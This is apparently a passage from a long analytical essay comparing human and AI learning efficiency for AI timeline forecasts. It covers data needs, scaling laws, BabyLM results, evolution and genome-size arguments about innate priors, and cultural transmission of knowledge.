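But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and how people behave. If we count all of those roughly 93,000 waking hours, the ratio for Tesla falls to about 3,600. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, only 70 times the teenager's total experience, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Patel also counts the 16 years and still puts the gap at 3 to 4 orders of magnitude or more. Mileage is a rough measure of training data because companies don't train on every mile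 their cars drive.

The network that steers a car is also small. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A brain has at least 3,000 times that many synapses. A small network may need more driving data because of its size.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with everything a fleet of cars has recorded. But he argues that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could train on the equivalent of 18 years of simulations, videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks companies would have used such an algorithm if anybody had one, because it would be far easier than what they did. One person who disagreed with him gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. Even if this bold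 claim about existing methods is right, two years is hundreds of times more driving than the teenager needs.

People can also learn repeatedly from the same experience by remembering it, and the sleeping brain replays some of the day's activity. If a person replayed every word ten times, 200 million words would become 2 billion, and Qwen 3 would have 18,000 times as much data as the person instead of 180,000 times. To close the gap this way, a person would have to replay each word 180,000 times.

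Artificial replay already works well for games. EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) learns a model of how a game works, uses it to plan its moves, and goes back over old games to learn more from them. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human benchmark, though people still did better on 11 of them.

Byrnes doesn't think this makes networks as efficient as people. A person replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything new, so replay takes the place of other experience. His example is AlphaZero, a program that played 40 million games against itself. Even if it needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million. This seems right for measuring how much work the learning took, but 100 is the better number for how much data it needed from outside.

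### Could a larger model make up the difference?

Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, 20 times that number, so one might hope that a network with as many parameters would learn as efficiently as a person.

The usual formula for language models suggests otherwise. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models in 2022 and measured the loss of each, which is how badly it predicts the next token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and fitted the formula again:

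L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first number is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data are. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. Because the terms are added, making the model larger does not reduce the data term.

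DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974

If the model had unlimited parameters, the size term would disappear, and the data term could rise to 0.157 without making the total worse. The data term would reach that value at about 1.9e11 tokens, which is 7.4 times less data than Chinchilla used but still more than 900 times as many words as a person gets.

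More generally, if a developer has divided the compute between size and data in the best way, and we write α and β for the exponents of N and D, then

largest possible saving = (1 + β ÷ α)^(1 ÷ β)

This gives about 7 with the new constants and 8.5 with Hoffmann's. Patel rounds it to 10. He concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, since they are thousands to millions of times more efficient than the models. Reusing text helps only a little more. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text. Unlimited parameters and four passes might therefore together reduce the data needed by a factor of 30.

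Could the formula be wrong for a network with far more parameters than data? Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fits worst there, but the models in question did worse than the formula predicts, so this doesn't help the case for larger models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, also found the largest errors where size and data are most out of balance. They propose a formula in which the two interact:

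L = (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^k + E

The new exponent k cancels when we compare two models with the same loss, so the expression for the largest saving stays the same. The fitted values of α and β would change, but they would have to fall from about 0.35 to below 0.06 to allow a 180,000-fold saving.

A better reason for caution is that loss may be the wrong thing to compare. With 200 million tokens and unlimited parameters, the formula gives a loss of 3.73, which is about equivalent to choosing among 42 equally likely next tokens, compared with 7 for Chinchilla. But according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, even small models like GPT-2 seem to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most useful work. The formula therefore shows that larger models of the current kind can't reach Chinchilla's loss with only as much text as a person gets, but it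 doesn't show how much text they would need to do a person's job.

### What can a network learn from a child's share of data?

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, has tested this directly since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, which *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) equates with what an English-speaking child hears by about age 12. The standard collection includes speech to children, other conversations, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia. Another track limits entrants to 10 million words.

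Since 2025 the organisers have also limited training, usually to ten passes through the data. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that entries in 2024 did better with more computation, and that the organisers considered hundreds of passes implausible as a model of childhood.

The models learn grammar well. One test, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 2025 models came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first round that human-scale data is enough to learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet by methods that resemble a child's.

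These models do much worse on other tasks. The 2025 models fell short of human scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Askari and colleagues tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, and those trained on 100 million words fell well short of children. The organisers also hoped to test the models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, but models trained on 100 million words couldn't reliably learn that way. An earlier study cited by Charpentier and colleagues found that the mechanism for this kind of learning appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

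Progress at the 100-million-word limit has been slow. The best new entry in that track in 2025 scored 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by the best version of the previous year's winning design. The 2026 workshop is in late October, but some teams have already published results. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that beats a simple GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests. The model also had the highest score in its track on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, but that score was only 59.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

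Changes to a network's design or training objective have helped most. The most popular idea in 2025 was to order the training text, usually from easy to hard, but this has rarely made much difference. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) suggests that design matters so much partly because, with as little data as a child gets, the built-in biases of the network and its training method largely determine the result.

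A child doesn't learn from text alone. BabyLM has allowed entrants to train on captioned pictures, but no such entry has beaten the organisers' baselines. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may be part of the reason.

Vong and colleagues came closer to a child's experience in 2024. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with a transcript of what people said to him. Their network learned to match each video frame with the words spoken around the same time. When given a word, such as "ball", and four frames, it chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, which looked quite different from the video, it was right about 35% of the time.

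This is impressive with data from about 1% of the child's waking hours, but the main test covered only 22 words, and a two-year-old can do much more than recognise a ball. Later in 2024, Long and colleagues released BabyView, which contains hundreds of hours of sharper video from several children. Networks trained on it improved with more data, but they did worse than networks trained on curated collections, especially at vision.

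Researchers can run a stricter test with animals, because they can control everything an animal sees. Pandey and colleagues raised newborn chicks in chambers where screens showed them a single object, and trained networks on simulated views from inside the same chambers. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites this experiment and BabyLM as evidence that networks learn about as well as brains in narrow, fair comparisons. That may be true of grammar and simple vision, but neither experiment tests the broad abilities that would matter for TAI.

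### How much of the gap is real?

Some people think most of the gap would disappear in a fairer comparison. They argue that a child sees and touches things while the model only reads, and that the brain is much larger than the networks it is usually compared with. The child may also start with useful expectations from evolution. And companies have had little reason to economise on data, because internet text is cheap and plentiful.

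Patel replies that these differences should matter less once a model has finished its basic training, but the model still needs a great deal of data for each new skill. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grade answers, even for tasks as mundane as formatting a Word document, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

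A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. But this doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has to read the manual again in the next conversation, whereas a person can build on what they learned for years. I think the gap in data needs between people and models is small for using new information briefly and large for acquiring lasting skills.

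People also interpret the remaining gap differently. Byrnes attributes it to the brain's algorithm, which no one has discovered yet. Those who think the gap is mostly an illusion expect that familiar methods, such as larger models and practice inside a learned model of the world, will close the rest by using more computation.

### Frugal with data, wasteful with computation

The lifetime anchor is an estimate of computation, and a learner can save data while using a lot of computation, or the reverse.

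| Learner | Words or tokens available | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Child, to age 12 | 1e8 | 4e23 |
| BabyLM baseline, about ten passes | 1e8 | 1e18 |
| Person, to age 18 | 2e8 | 6e23 |
| Largest Qwen 3 model | 3.6e13 | 5e24 |

The figures assume 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and, for the models, 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use. The largest Qwen 3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token.

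That model was trained on 180,000 times as many words as a person encounters but used only about 8 times as much computation. A brain performs roughly 3e15 FLOP for every word a person hears or reads, more than 20,000 times what the model performs per token. Much of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, but the difference is large enough that the extra computation could still help a brain learn more from each word.

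The BabyLM baseline is trained on about as many words as a child hears, but with about 300,000 times less computation than a child's brain uses. Choshen and colleagues decided against a limit on computation partly because entries probably use less than a child's brain does. In the 2025 round, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the text-only tracks. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) tests a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, using more computation in place of parameters. With a tenth of the GPT-2 baseline's parameters, the model scored 35.4 overall in the 10-million-word track, against 37.4 for the baseline. But none of these models used nearly as much computation as a child's brain, so their results can't show what a network could learn from 100 million words if it used 4e23 FLOP well.

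If people need little data because their brains do a lot of computation on each word, the lifetime figure of about 1e24 FLOP already includes that computation, even what the brain uses to replay memories during sleep. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much, so learning from less data doesn't have to take more computation than frontier training runs already use. A machine that learned as a person does would need about 1e24 FLOP if it could start with whatever a newborn's brain already has.

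## Did evolution do most of the learning in advance?

A child may be able to learn so much with only 1e24 FLOP because evolution had already produced a brain that is very good at learning. If so, childhood is only the last step and takes the least compute, and engineers who start with a random network have much more to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of Cotra's report, argues that a person's training data include everything their ancestors observed, as well as what the person observed as a child.

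An innate prior is whatever a learner has before it starts learning, such as its network layout, learning rules, drives, and built-in expectations. The claim is that evolution used far more computation to find a child's innate prior than the child needs to learn with it.

Cotra's long-horizon, genome and evolution anchors all assume that TAI needs some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning quickly, and that engineers will have to select for it too. She gave these anchors a combined weight of 35%, seven times that of the lifetime anchor.

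### One search inside another

Learning is a search for useful synapse strengths within one life, while evolution is a search for useful genomes over many lives. Each genome directs the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns. Animals that do well pass on their genes with a few mutations, so genomes that build better learners become more common. What an animal learns doesn't get stored in its genes, so its offspring have to start learning again, but they may start with a slightly better brain.

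AI researchers call a similar arrangement meta-learning. They use a slow training method to find a model that can learn new tasks quickly by itself. GPT-3 partly fits this description, since after training it could pick up a simple pattern from a few examples.

Cotra's best guess was that evolution had improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations. It could have acted on the brain's architecture, its systems for motivation and attention, its development in childhood, and its rules for changing synapses. This kind of search is slow because you can't tell how good a learner is until it has had time to learn. Animal generations last months or years, so she thought training a model to learn well might need a horizon of that length.

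### How much computation did evolution do?

To get her figure of 1e41 FLOP, Cotra treats the average animal in evolutionary history as a nematode worm. Almost all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split off from other forms of life, about 6e8 years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

Between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes are alive at any time. One species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so her 10,000 FLOP/s for each worm is a little more than one FLOP per synapse per second. Then

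1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

Adding large brains to the estimate would make little difference. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform 7e24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms, and people did not exist for most of those 600 million years.

The total could be too low. It leaves out evolution before neurons, and for the smallest animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. It also leaves out the animals' environment, which engineers would have to simulate to repeat the process. Nuño Sempere raised this last criticism. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation the environment would add, but made little progress.

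Ahuja and Schmidt then checked the total against the energy Earth receives from the Sun, which they converted into FLOP at the rate a human brain or a whole human body achieves. This gave upper limits of 6e40 FLOP using the brain's rate and 2e40 FLOP using the body's, slightly below 1e41. At 1e15 FLOP/s for 20 watts, all the sunlight of the past 600 million years could power about 1e47 FLOP, so limits this low are right only if less than a millionth of the energy reached nervous systems. That is plausible, because plants capture little of the sunlight and animals eat only some of the plants. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that it might contain errors.

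The larger question is how much of the 1e41 FLOP was necessary to produce human intelligence. Astral Codex Ten points out that the evolution of Australia's marsupials, for example, probably didn't contribute to it. Most of the computation took place in animals very unlike us. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, notes that the first placental mammals already had the basic organisation of the neocortex about 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. He sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack.

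Suppose that 100,000 people were alive at any time during the past 300,000 years. Their brains would have performed

1e5 people × 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e13 seconds = 1e33 FLOP

This is a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor. Anyone who could start from a system with a mouse's abilities might therefore need far less than 1e41 FLOP for the remaining search.

### What does a newborn start with?

Zador, a neuroscientist, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that learning plays a smaller part than AI researchers tend to assume. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches. Elaborate behaviour can also be inherited. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by a mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

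Zador gives a simple reason why evolution should favour innate ability. If one species is born with 98% of its adult ability, and a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to reach 98%, more of the first species will survive that month. But he acknowledges that learning can be worth the delay when it eventually leads to better performance or when the environment changes quickly. People may spend longer learning than any other animal, so a colt or a spider is a poor guide to how much a child inherits.

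In many cases, the genome seems to provide a framework that experience fills in. Rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular location. A map made of these cells appears the first time a young rat explores outside its nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the rat has to learn each map. Face recognition is similar. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight, but babies still have to learn what their mother's face looks like.

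Psychologists have also looked for innate knowledge of objects. They measure how long babies look, because babies tend to look longer at what is new or surprising. In 1983 Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the partly hidden rod to be a single object. In 1992 Wynn let five-month-olds watch her put one doll and then another behind a screen. The babies looked longer if she then removed the screen to show one doll instead of two.

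But a four-month-old has already had time to learn. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a baby's brain performs about 1e22 FLOP in four months, and in that time the baby sees many objects pass behind others. When Slater and colleagues tried the rod experiment with newborns in 1990, they got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen two pieces before. Babies may therefore learn very quickly to expect objects to continue behind other objects, perhaps with the help of a simpler innate bias.

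A small innate bias can make a lot of later learning possible. In 2012 Ullman and colleagues built a computer model of an infant that started with a detector for one object setting another in motion. The object causing the motion is often a hand, so the model could use this cue to learn what hands look like. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so a learner that recognizes both hands and faces could then learn to tell where someone is looking.

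### Could evolution tell a child what to learn?

Drives are another possible part of the innate prior. An article in Asterisk magazine describes a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the neocortex, resembles an untrained network at birth. The steering part, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has wiring that the genome largely fixes, and it rewards an animal for things like food, warmth, play and exploration. Children pay attention to faces and voices, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns, so each species learns different things with much the same learning machinery.

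It is hard to see how genes could do this for anything complicated. You might feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire, but no gene can pick out the neurons that will come to represent "scientist". Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict what the steering part is about to do, such as make the animal laugh or flee. If activity in certain neurons helps a circuit predict this, the circuit strengthens its connections to them. In this way, a fixed set of reactions could guide learning about things our ancestors never saw.

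Asterisk says the details are far from validated, but it cites some evidence for the general picture. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each of which sends signals to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had built most of the brain's detail into the steering part and left the learning part fairly uniform.

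### Giving artificial networks an innate prior

Researchers can also test the idea by giving a network a prior and checking whether it learns better. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network as a kind of genome for a large one. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network on a task for several steps, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, and then restarted the large network from the small network's output. They repeated this cycle until the large network performed the task well from its starting connections, without further training.

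| Task | Compression of the connections | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Each task has ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The experiment shows that a short description can produce a network with a specific skill, much as a deer mouse's genome produces a mouse that can dig.

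The networks had a head start on the photographs but then learned no faster than networks that started from scratch. When Shuvaev and colleagues tried to teach the digit network to recognise clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a random network. The first two layers of the photograph network did help a new network learn to read house numbers, and they helped more when the researchers passed them on through the small network than when they copied them directly. But passing on the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch. To learn with little compute, a child needs a prior that helps with unfamiliar tasks, and these results offer only limited evidence for such a prior.

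McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to provide such a prior for language. They began with a Bayesian model, a program that compares many possible grammars and assigns higher initial probability to simpler ones. They used it to generate artificial languages and trained a network on one after another, adjusting its initial weights so that it would need few examples to learn the next. The resulting network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model to learn a new artificial language, while an ordinary network needed many more. The pretrained network could also learn from several million words of English spoken to children, but on that data it did only slightly better than an ordinary network.

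In both studies, the researchers found the prior without simulating evolution. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, for both the outer and the inner search. McCoy and Griffiths also took the content of the prior from a model that people had written.

### How much can a genome hold?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, so even if the whole genome described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 to 170,000 synapses.

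Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of the connections in the human cortex alone would take at least 1e15 bits. The cortex has about 1e10 neurons, each with thousands of connections, and it takes 33 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. The list is too long for the human genome to hold, so a person cannot inherit every connection. The worm *C. elegans* could, because a table of all possible connections among its 302 neurons takes about 9e4 bits and its genome holds 2e8, enough to store the table 2,000 times.

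A genome can still specify a large brain by using short rules, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which works for a grid of any size. Rules like this can produce repeated structures, but they can't store the words, faces and facts that a child learns. Whatever evolution learned about the world in 1e41 FLOP had to fit into 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for building the rest of the body. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 500 times as much.

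Genome size is only an upper limit on how much information an animal inherits. Mice have essentially the same amount of DNA as people, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the Japanese canopy plant has 50 times as much.

The limit makes it very unlikely that a newborn has a large store of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the innate prior was easy to find. A safe's combination may have only six digits, but a thief with no clues may have to try a million of them. Similarly, finding a short program for learning might take an enormous search.

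Cotra's genome anchor assumes that engineers could search for something as compact as a genome, and she checked this against the results available in 2020. She considered a model a tenth as fast as a mouse's brain that could learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour. If engineers only had to find the anchor's 7.5e8 parameters, and each took an hour-long trial, training would take

1e11 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5e8 trials = 2.7e23 FLOP

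At 2020 prices, this would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way, and none had succeeded. She estimated that training would have cost about $200 million if the model had as many parameters as an ordinary network of that speed, which would explain why they failed. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. It suggests that, in 2020 at least, nobody knew how to take advantage of the genome's small size.

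### Do engineers have to repeat the search?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the human genome to the code for training an AI program, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained model. He matches evolution to the engineers' work of writing the code, not to the training run.

He supports this with the history of technology. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't evolve their aircraft over thousands of generations. People have also written almost every well-known learning algorithm by hand. Programmers wrote even the complicated one behind AlphaStar, except perhaps for some of its settings.

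Byrnes also suggests that automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks is a good example, since it can classify thousands of pictures a second and has to account for every shape and colour of truck. Learning algorithms are less suitable, because one may have to run for weeks on a supercomputer before anyone can tell how good it is, and because he expects such an algorithm to rest on a few simple principles, such as that things usually consist of other things.

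A full trial of a humanlike learner takes 1e24 FLOP, while Cannell's estimate for a *C. elegans* worm was 1e11. Evolution could therefore test ten trillion worms with the compute needed for one human childhood. Blind search is a very compute-intensive way to choose between humanlike learners, since an engineer would need 1e30 FLOP to test a million of them on full childhoods.

Cotra expected people to have more trouble writing the algorithm. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more sample-efficient, so she thought it relatively unlikely that anyone would hand-design a method as efficient as human learning. She expected researchers to find such a method through meta-learning instead. Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3 learned to learn in this way to some extent, but doubts that this type of learning would be enough for artificial general intelligence.

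The comparison with aeroplanes shows that engineers can avoid an evolutionary search once they understand how something works, but it doesn't show when they will understand how people learn. Byrnes's claim that the principles are simple is also easier to accept for the learning part of the brain than for the steering part. Engineers can ignore much of the steering part, since an AI system doesn't need to control a heartbeat or be afraid of spiders. But if children learn so well because their drives direct them to the right things at the right age, engineers will need some substitute for those drives. Byrnes expects engineers to start with simple rewards and improve them by trial and error.

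Even if engineers have to search, they can probably do it more efficiently than evolution did. Whether an animal reproduces depends on luck, disease and the weather as well as on how well it learns. Engineers can test for learning more directly, and gradient descent calculates how to improve each parameter, whereas mutations are random.

### Somewhere between evolution and a single brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks the compute needed to build an artificial mind depends mostly on how much its builders know. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines researchers in 1960 with an unlimited computer. They knew so little about intelligence that their quickest route might have been to evolve it from scratch, which he estimates would take about 10^43 operations. He estimates that knowing about gradient descent had already reduced this requirement by about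 ten orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who insists on using biology should picture the compute requirement falling, as knowledge accumulates, from the computation evolution used to produce brains towards the computation needed to run a single brain. The lifetime figure lies between the two, and is higher than the second because it includes all the learning that produces an adult brain.

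Yudkowsky called both figures bad anchors and thought this picture would help people make smaller mistakes, not good forecasts. He compares the whole approach to predicting that AI will arrive when computers can use 20 watts, since that is what a brain uses. This seems too dismissive, because a brain shows that some learning algorithm works with about 1e24 FLOP. But he is right that we can't tell from the figures how quickly the requirement will fall.

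Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview that he is wary of using animals as a model for AI because so much of their behaviour is built in. He gave the example of a zebra, which can run soon after birth. Since engineers can't rerun evolution, he regards pretraining, the initial training on internet text, as a crude substitute for it. He thinks pretraining gives a model both knowledge and the ability to learn from a prompt.

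Ilya Sutskever was more inclined to think that people have a better way of learning. In November 2025 he said that evolution could plausibly explain why we are so good at seeing, hearing and moving, because our ancestors had been doing these things for a very long time. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution has had no time to prepare us for those.

Sutskever's argument is strong evidence that we don't inherit all our abilities as specific knowledge. It is compatible with evolution having produced a general method of learning, which could easily fit into the genome. If that is what evolution contributed, it is the kind of thing Byrnes expects engineers to write themselves. If Karpathy is right about pretraining, engineers have already found an automated way to produce some of it with less than 1e27 FLOP.

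### Where does the cost show up?

Learning with little compute requires a good innate prior, and finding one takes work. If pretraining provides the prior, the compute used to find it is part of the training run, which can then total much more than 1e24 FLOP. If researchers write a better learning algorithm instead, most of the cost is their salaries and experiments, and the training run itself can use little compute.

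In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes guesses that one or two full-length training runs, along with many smaller studies, might be enough to find a working algorithm. He believes OpenAI trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, after using smaller models to choose its settings. If researchers instead needed 1,000 full childhood-length runs, they would use 1e27 FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4. That would cost about $1.7 billion at the rental price used earlier, but the compute would still be 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

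If we divided evolution's estimated 1e41 FLOP equally among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, each person's share would be 1e30 FLOP, a million times the lifetime figure. But a child born today inherits the result of that computation without repeating any of it. A company that had found an equally good algorithm could likewise copy it for every later model, so 1e24 FLOP could be the right estimate for a training run even if the research that made it possible had used far more compute.

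## How much of a person's learning was done by other people?

A child also inherits things that aren't in the genome. A thirty-year-old scientist uses a language, a number system, algebra and statistics that earlier people worked out over thousands of years. She learned them from parents, teachers and books in about twenty years. The lifetime figure counts only the computation in her brain. If we include the computation in the brains of the people who developed what she learned, the total behind her abilities is much more than 1e24 FLOP.

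*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) uses a similar idea to explain why human abilities grew so quickly. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on much of what they had learned, each generation could start roughly where the last one stopped.

Jan Kulveit disputed this account in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals had ways to pass things on long before people existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two brain regions respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another animal make it. If passing on more would have been so useful, it is odd that the ability to do so didn't evolve sooner. Kulveit suspects that something else changed first and made it worth passing on more. His objection doesn't affect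 the argument about the scientist, because he agrees that culture matters a great deal and describes it as a search that runs on many brains at once and continues after any of them dies.

### Are children better than apes at learning from others?

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether people are better than apes at thinking in general or mainly at learning from one another. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or reaching it with a stick. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or understanding a gesture.

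On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes got 33 to 36%. One social task involved food inside a tube. According to a news report, *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007), the apes bit the tube or tried to break it, while the children copied the experimenter's method.

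The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a human brain is about three times as large as an ape's. If computation scales with brain size, the two groups had done similar amounts of computation by the time of the test, about 1e23 FLOP per chimpanzee and 8e22 per child. They were equally good at the physical tasks, but the children were twice as good at the social ones.

This fits the idea that evolution made children especially good at learning what other people know. But the children had already been using language for about a year, and a human experimenter may have suited them better than it suited the apes. The tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 monkeys, which did about as well as the apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). *Ravens parallel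 great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Their experiment doesn't test this, and an experiment that did would be cruel. The closest evidence comes from deaf children whose hearing parents don't know a sign language.

In 2011 Spaepen and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up this way and communicated with gestures they had made up at home. They had jobs and handled money. They held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but above three the number was often only approximate. In 2009 Pyers and Senghas studied a sign language that deaf Nicaraguans had created after new schools brought them together. The first signers had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. They were worse than signers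 about ten years younger at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, but they improved after they learned the missing signs.

These studies are small, and people who grow up without a language miss other things too. But the homesigners had ordinary human brains and decades of experience, and they hadn't invented exact counting. A lifetime of computation seems to produce quite different abilities depending on what other people pass on.

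### What do teaching and language add?

Copying alone has limits, because the learner has to guess which parts of a movement matter. In 2015 Morgan and colleagues asked 184 adults to make sharp stone flakes, one of the oldest human technologies, with each person in a chain learning from the one before. Some could only examine finished flakes, others could watch, and others had a teacher who could gesture or talk. People who only watched did no better than those who only examined finished flakes. Teaching helped, especially when the teacher could talk.

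A teacher can also see what a learner is getting wrong and adjust. In a 1978 experiment by Wood and colleagues, a tutor showed three- and four-year-olds how to build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The children learned best when the tutor gave more help after a failure and less after a success. Tutoring gives school pupils a useful but moderate benefit. A 2020 review of 96 randomised trials by Nickow and colleagues found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 64% of it.

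Language lets a learner skip the experience altogether. Someone who hears that a certain berry is poisonous doesn't have to eat it, though several people may have died before anyone could give the warning. The warning itself takes very little computation. A person hears or reads about 200 million words by age 18. At 150 words a minute, it would take about 8e7 seconds to say them all aloud, during which a speaker's brain performs

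8e7 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s = 8e22 FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the lifetime figure. Even if one adult gave a child undivided attention for every waking hour until age 18, the adult's brain would perform only about 4e23 FLOP in that time. So if a large amount of computation is hidden in culture, nearly all of it went into discovering things rather than passing them on.

### How do discoveries accumulate?

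People can improve something over generations without understanding it. In a 2019 experiment by Derex and colleagues, people took turns adjusting four weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person had a few attempts and could see the previous person's last settings. After five people the wheels were faster, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the first. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* concludes from experiments like this that improvements can accumulate as long as people copy selectively, even if nobody knows why the improvements work.

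The term "collective brain" comes from Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution. They argue that inventions depend less on a few geniuses than on how many people exchange ideas, how accurately they copy one another, and how varied their ideas are. In 2014 they and two colleagues tested the effect of having more people to learn from. Participants had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then write advice for the next generation. Some received advice from one person and others from five. After ten generations, the groups with five teachers had become much more skilled, while those with one had not.

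It is harder to show that this explains real history. Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because too few people remained to maintain the skills. Some archaeologists dispute both the evidence for the loss and the explanation.

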